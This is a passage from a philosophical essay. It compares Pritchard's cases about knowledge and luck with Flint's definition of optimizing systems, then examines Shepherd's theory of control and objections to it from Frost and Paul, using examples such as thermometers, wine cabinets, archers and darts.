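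| Temp reads a broken thermometer while a helper matches the room to it | yes | yes | the helper's |
| A woman blindly presses the best of a million buttons | yes | no, her finger could have landed elsewhere | nobody's |
| A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley | yes | yes, from anywhere on the slopes | the ball's and the valley's together |
| A cap keeps the water in a bottle | yes | yes, unless somebody removes the cap | mainly its designer's |
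| A liver keeps its owner well enough to earn money | yes | only while the owner has work | the owner's |
| Filan wins at Go with a master in reserve | yes | yes, the master would probably have won | Filan's |
| A mouse on ice learns where the cheese usually is | usually | yes, if it has time to learn | the mouse's |

Carter, for example, would deny that Henry succeeded mainly because of his ability, and Flint would not single out any part of a person as the source of their income.

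The answers to the second and third questions vary independently. Henry and Filan both succeeded by their own doing, but only Filan's side would still have succeeded if things had been different. Temp's success was as dependable as Filan's, but it was somebody else's doing. We can get all four combinations without changing the goal, by trying to keep wine at 12°C in different ways:

- A working cabinet with a firm plug keeps the wine cool by itself, and does so dependably.
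- A working cabinet with a loose plug also does it by itself, but a passing cat could easily have stopped it.
- A broken cabinet in a deep cellar holds wine that stays at 12°C dependably, but only because of the surrounding rock.
- A broken cabinet in a garden shed holds wine that happens to be at 12°C on one mild morning.

Pritchard used Temp and Henry to argue that safety and ability are separate conditions on knowledge. The four cabinets likewise show that robustness and attribution can each occur without the other. This doesn't mean that a definition of optimization needs both, since Flint can say that he is only describing a tendency of whole systems. But measuring how dependably the wine stays cool isn't enough to establish whether the *cabinet* is cooling it.

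### Raising the room by three degrees

Temp and a person with a working thermometer both have dependably true beliefs, so comparing them helps show what robustness leaves out. We can describe each of them, together with the room, as a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes over time according to a rule.

Let *b* be the temperature the person believes the room to have, and *r* its actual temperature. The target set contains every state in which *b* = *r*. Each person believes whatever the dial shows, so *b* is also the reading. Suppose that half of any difference between *b* and *r* disappears every minute, because a thermometer takes time to respond and a helper takes time to warm or cool a room. The rules are then:

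- With a working thermometer, new *b* = *b* + ½(*r* − *b*), and *r* stays the same.
- With the helper, new *r* = *r* + ½(*b* − *r*), and *b* stays the same.

Both rooms start at 19°C, and both people believe this. Temp's broken dial fluctuates randomly, but we can suppose it stays at 19°C for a few minutes. Someone then raises the temperature of each room by 3°C.

| Minutes later | Belief, working thermometer | Room, working thermometer | Belief, helper | Room, helper | Difference in both |
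|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 22 | 3 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 22 | 19 | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 21.25 | 22 | 19 | 19.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 21.625 | 22 | 19 | 19.375 | 0.375 |
| Eventually | 22 | 22 | 19 | 19 | 0 |

The difference between belief and temperature shrinks at the same rate in both rooms, from any starting point. The two systems therefore have the same target set, the same basin of attraction and the same ability to recover from this disturbance. Both are optimizing systems by Flint's definition, and we can't distinguish them by their robust convergence to the target. We could distinguish them by choosing another target, such as a room at 19°C, but that would no longer test whether the person's belief is true.

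Flint has also written a series of essays on knowledge, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), in which he asks what it would mean, in terms of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. He considers four accounts and finds counterexamples to each. One of them uses *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. Temp's room suggests a further reason to reject this account. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether the temperature determines the belief or the belief determines the temperature.

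In the room with a working thermometer, the belief follows the temperature up to 22°C, whereas in the room with the helper, the temperature comes back down to match the belief. Pritchard found this difference in direction of fit in the case, and we can now see it in an experiment.

But warming the room is not a sufficient test. Suppose a woman has set a reliable thermostat to 19°C and therefore believes her room is at 19°C. If someone warms the room, her belief stays the same and the thermostat brings the temperature back, just as the helper does in Temp's room. Yet in ordinary circumstances she surely knows how warm her room is.

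Kenton and colleagues' test for agents does better here, because it involves changing a mechanism and asking who would adapt if they knew about the change. We can apply it to all three people:

- Someone alters the woman's thermostat so that it keeps the room 3 degrees warmer than its setting, and tells her. She now believes that the room is at 22°C, and she is right.
- Someone alters the working thermometer so that it reads 3 degrees too high, and tells its owner. The dial shows 22°C in a room at 19°C. He subtracts 3, believes that it is 19°C, and is right.
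- Someone alters Temp's dial so that it shows 3 degrees more than it otherwise would, and tells him. The dial shows 22°C, and he too subtracts 3 and believes that it is 19°C. But the helper has brought the room to 22°C to match the dial, so Temp is wrong.

Temp has the same skill as the owner of the working thermometer, but using that skill in his room leads him into error. This is good evidence that his skill had not been making his beliefs true. The test also gives the right answer about Plantinga's man with the brain lesion. His belief that he has a lesion follows the facts, since he would not have it without the lesion, but nothing he learned about lesions would make him adjust it.

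This works only if we hold the helper's behavior fixed. A cleverer helper who heard about the altered dial could bring the room to 19°C and keep Temp's belief true. The Go master would have spoiled a test of Filan's skill in a similar way. Kenton and colleagues' full procedure would also be less useful than this simpler version, because it merges agents who share a goal, and both Temp and the helper want Temp's belief to match the room.

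### Where the parallel breaks down

Safety and a wide basin of attraction both concern success in circumstances that did not arise, but they differ in how much remote circumstances matter. A belief is safe if it could not *easily* have been false, and Pritchard thinks we tolerate the possibility of error more as it becomes more remote. The width of a basin, however, depends on remote starting points as much as on near ones.

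A system can therefore have a wide basin and still be close to the basin's edge. The program that found √2 by gradient descent succeeds from every starting estimate between 0 and √7, which is about 2.646. If it starts from 1, the nearest edge is 1 unit away, so a nudge of 0.01 would not stop it from finding √2. If it starts from 2.64, the edge is only about 0.006 away, and a nudge of 0.01 to 2.65 would take it to −√2 instead. Conversely, a marble in an egg cup has a tiny basin, but it is safe if the cup is in a locked cupboard.

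Henry is like the program that starts from 2.64. His method of recognising barns works almost everywhere in the country, but he is using it close to where it fails. This may partly explain why people disagree about him. Those who consider how widely his method works will be impressed by it, while those who consider how close he is to a mistake will not.

Another difference is that knowledge is attributed to a single belief, whereas Flint's definition describes a tendency. The wine cabinet whose compressor jammed tends to bring wine to 12°C, but on that occasion a draught did so instead. The cabinet's long record of success doesn't make that accident its achievement. An optimizing system therefore corresponds most closely to a competence, not to a piece of knowledge. Knowledge corresponds to a particular success that a system reached *through* its tendency, which Flint's definition doesn't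 cover.

The aim of a belief is also easier to identify. A belief is correct if it is true, and nobody has to choose that standard. For a system, somebody has to choose the target set, and the choice can change the verdict, as it did for the moving billiard balls. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) gives an example in which the aims of belief and action conflict. Harriet is a high jumper who always sees the bar as higher than it is, so she jumps harder and clears it more reliably than she would if she saw it correctly. Her belief is false, but it is a useful part of a system for getting over the bar.

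Finally, most people think it is better to know something than to be right by luck. Plato asked why, since a traveller with a mere true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. Calling a belief knowledge is a kind of praise, unlike calling a thing an optimizer. A virus that spreads despite every precaution is robust, but we would much prefer one that had infected a few people by accident. The comparison with optimization can help us see how a success came about, but it can't explain why knowledge is valuable.

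### Shepherd's theory of control

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd's theory of action concerns both dependable success and how a particular success came about. Its central idea is *control*, a word that engineers and biologists also apply to systems that are not agents. He first set it out in *The contours of control* (2013) and developed it in *The Shape of Agency*.

In one of Shepherd's examples, Frankie is a hopeless baseball player who usually misses the ball even when it is still. Just after seeing a film about believing in oneself, he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. His intention helped to cause exactly what he intended, but he had almost no control over the result. Shepherd thinks we can see this by asking how often Frankie would succeed if the ball came slightly faster or lower, or if he were a little more tired.

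An agent's degree of control over a result is the agent's rate of success across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. This rate depends on how exact the result has to be. Suppose Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. If he hits it 11 times, his control over hitting it is 0.11. If he comes within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, his control over those results is 0.46 and 0.82.

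It also depends on which circumstances we include. Shepherd calls control *narrow* when we vary only the agent's own condition, such as tiredness or attention, and *wide* when we vary the surroundings. A professional throws darts well in any pub, whereas an amateur may do so only in his usual pub with his own darts. This resembles Sosa's distinction between an agent's shape and situation, with the advantage that we can attach a number to each kind of control. Shepherd doubts that there is such a thing as a person's total control over their behavior.

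So far, this is an account of *having* control. *Using* it on a particular occasion requires more. According to Shepherd, an agent exercises a given degree of control if and only if:

1. the agent's behavior matches the agent's plan to that degree;
2. this level of success is normal for the agent in circumstances like these;
3. the behavior comes about by a causal route that leads to this level of success often enough in such circumstances;
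4. the plan is among the causes of the behavior.

The third condition is meant to exclude deviant causal chains. In Davidson's example, a man tries to kill someone by shooting him and misses by a mile, but the noise scares a herd of pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man got the result he wanted, but shots that miss don't usually kill people this way.

How well someone usually does in "circumstances like these" depends on which circumstances we count as alike. Shepherd imagines a man called Tormund who is anxious but well rested. He usually does badly if we consider only occasions when he is anxious, and well if we consider only occasions when he is rested. Shepherd therefore starts from the actual occasion and includes everything about it that affects the result, here both the anxiety and the rest. This is a sensible way to choose the circumstances, but we still have to decide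 how far each of them may vary.

The theory also separates control from the result of a single attempt. Dwight makes half of his free throws. If he makes one and misses the next, and only random noise accounts for the difference, Shepherd says that Dwight exercised equal control both times. Dwight can therefore be partly lucky that a shot went in even though he controlled the shot.

### Help that always comes

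Shepherd's theory seems to answer two of our three questions: whether the agent would have succeeded under variation, and whose doing the success was. But both answers depend on variation, because he defines the right causal route as one that usually works. This matters when outside help is reliable.

Shepherd discusses an archer, Robin, who shoots round a bend. A wind he doesn't know about pushes the arrow off course, but the arrow's tail then grazes a tree, which puts the arrow back on course. Sosa denies that an archer hits the target intentionally in cases like this, because the hit does not manifest his competence. Shepherd replies that if the wind and the tree always work this way, they are part of how arrows fly there. On his view, Robin hits the target intentionally, and it seems otherwise only because we imagine a day when the wind blows differently.

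This is plausible for Robin, because whether he hits still depends on where he aims. But suppose a hidden assistant always slides the target to wherever the arrow is about to land. The archer plans to hit the target and does, by a route that never fails in those circumstances. He seems to meet all four conditions, although he would have hit the target wherever he aimed. He is in the same position as Temp. To tell this archer from Robin, we have to ask what happens when the aim changes, not just how often the arrow hits.

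Kim Frost raises a more extreme version of the problem in *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021). Frost imagines a world in which a jealous demigod blocks every ordinary causal process and produces the usual result himself. Scientists there could build models that predicted people's behavior perfectly well, although every causal chain was deviant. Frost concludes that Shepherd has moved past the problem of deviant causation without solving it. Shepherd accepts something close to this. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a special ingredient that makes causation non-deviant, and that the proper solution is to show why the problem need not trouble us.

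In the same discussion, Sarah Paul objects that the theory is too permissive when success is easy. If Davidson's unnerved climber was holding the rope so loosely that almost any movement would have released it, his nervous twitch was part of a reliable route to success. Paul thinks it matters whether the content of the plan made the movement reasonable or merely upset him.

Shepherd accepts that his theory has this consequence when success really is that easy. In his example, an angel balanced on the head of a pin has intentions that produce completely random movements. Any movement will make the angel fall, so if it intends to fall, Shepherd counts the fall as non-deviantly caused. He thinks the standard examples seem deviant because we imagine that the agent planned to drop the rope or spill the drink in a particular, more controlled way.

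Paul's objection still seems right. A 100% success rate is not a sign of control if random movements would succeed just as often. Yudkowsky's measure has many faults, but it handles this case well. If the default is a random movement, the angel would have fallen anyway, so its fall scores zero bits. A theory of control could do the same by comparing the agent's success rate with that of random behavior in the same circumstances.

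Frost thinks the theory is also too strict. Shepherd recalls losing his last school basketball game when an opponent, in the air with his back to the basket, flipped up a shot that rolled over the rim and in. Shepherd says the player did not make the shot intentionally, because he could hardly ever have repeated it. Frost replies that the player threw the ball towards the basket because he knew where it was, so the shot was nothing like winning a lottery. Frost also gives the example of a would-be murderer with advanced Parkinson's disease who fires clumsily into a dark room, hoping to hit his victim. If he does, most people would call it intentional murder, however unlikely he was to succeed.

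Shepherd answers that parts of what the basketball player did were intentional, and that we shouldn't base a theory of intentional action on judgements about guilt. The murderer might be fully responsible for the death without having killed intentionally in Shepherd's sense. The question "whose doing was it?" can therefore be about blame or about skill. The murderer is to blame for the death, but the death doesn't show that he is any good at shooting. Only skill matters for comparing knowledge with optimization, so the murderer is a less serious problem here than the archer with the moving target.

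Other philosophers still doubt that the theory separates control from mere causation. *From causation to conscious control* (2023) argues that it does not, and suggests starting instead from Elizabeth Anscombe's work, which emphasized the special knowledge people have of their own intentional actions. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, consider the related idea that control makes an action non-accidental because control requires knowledge. If that were true, explaining knowledge in terms of control would be circular. We would also need a different account of the wine cabinet, which knows nothing but controls the wine's temperature in the engineer's sense.
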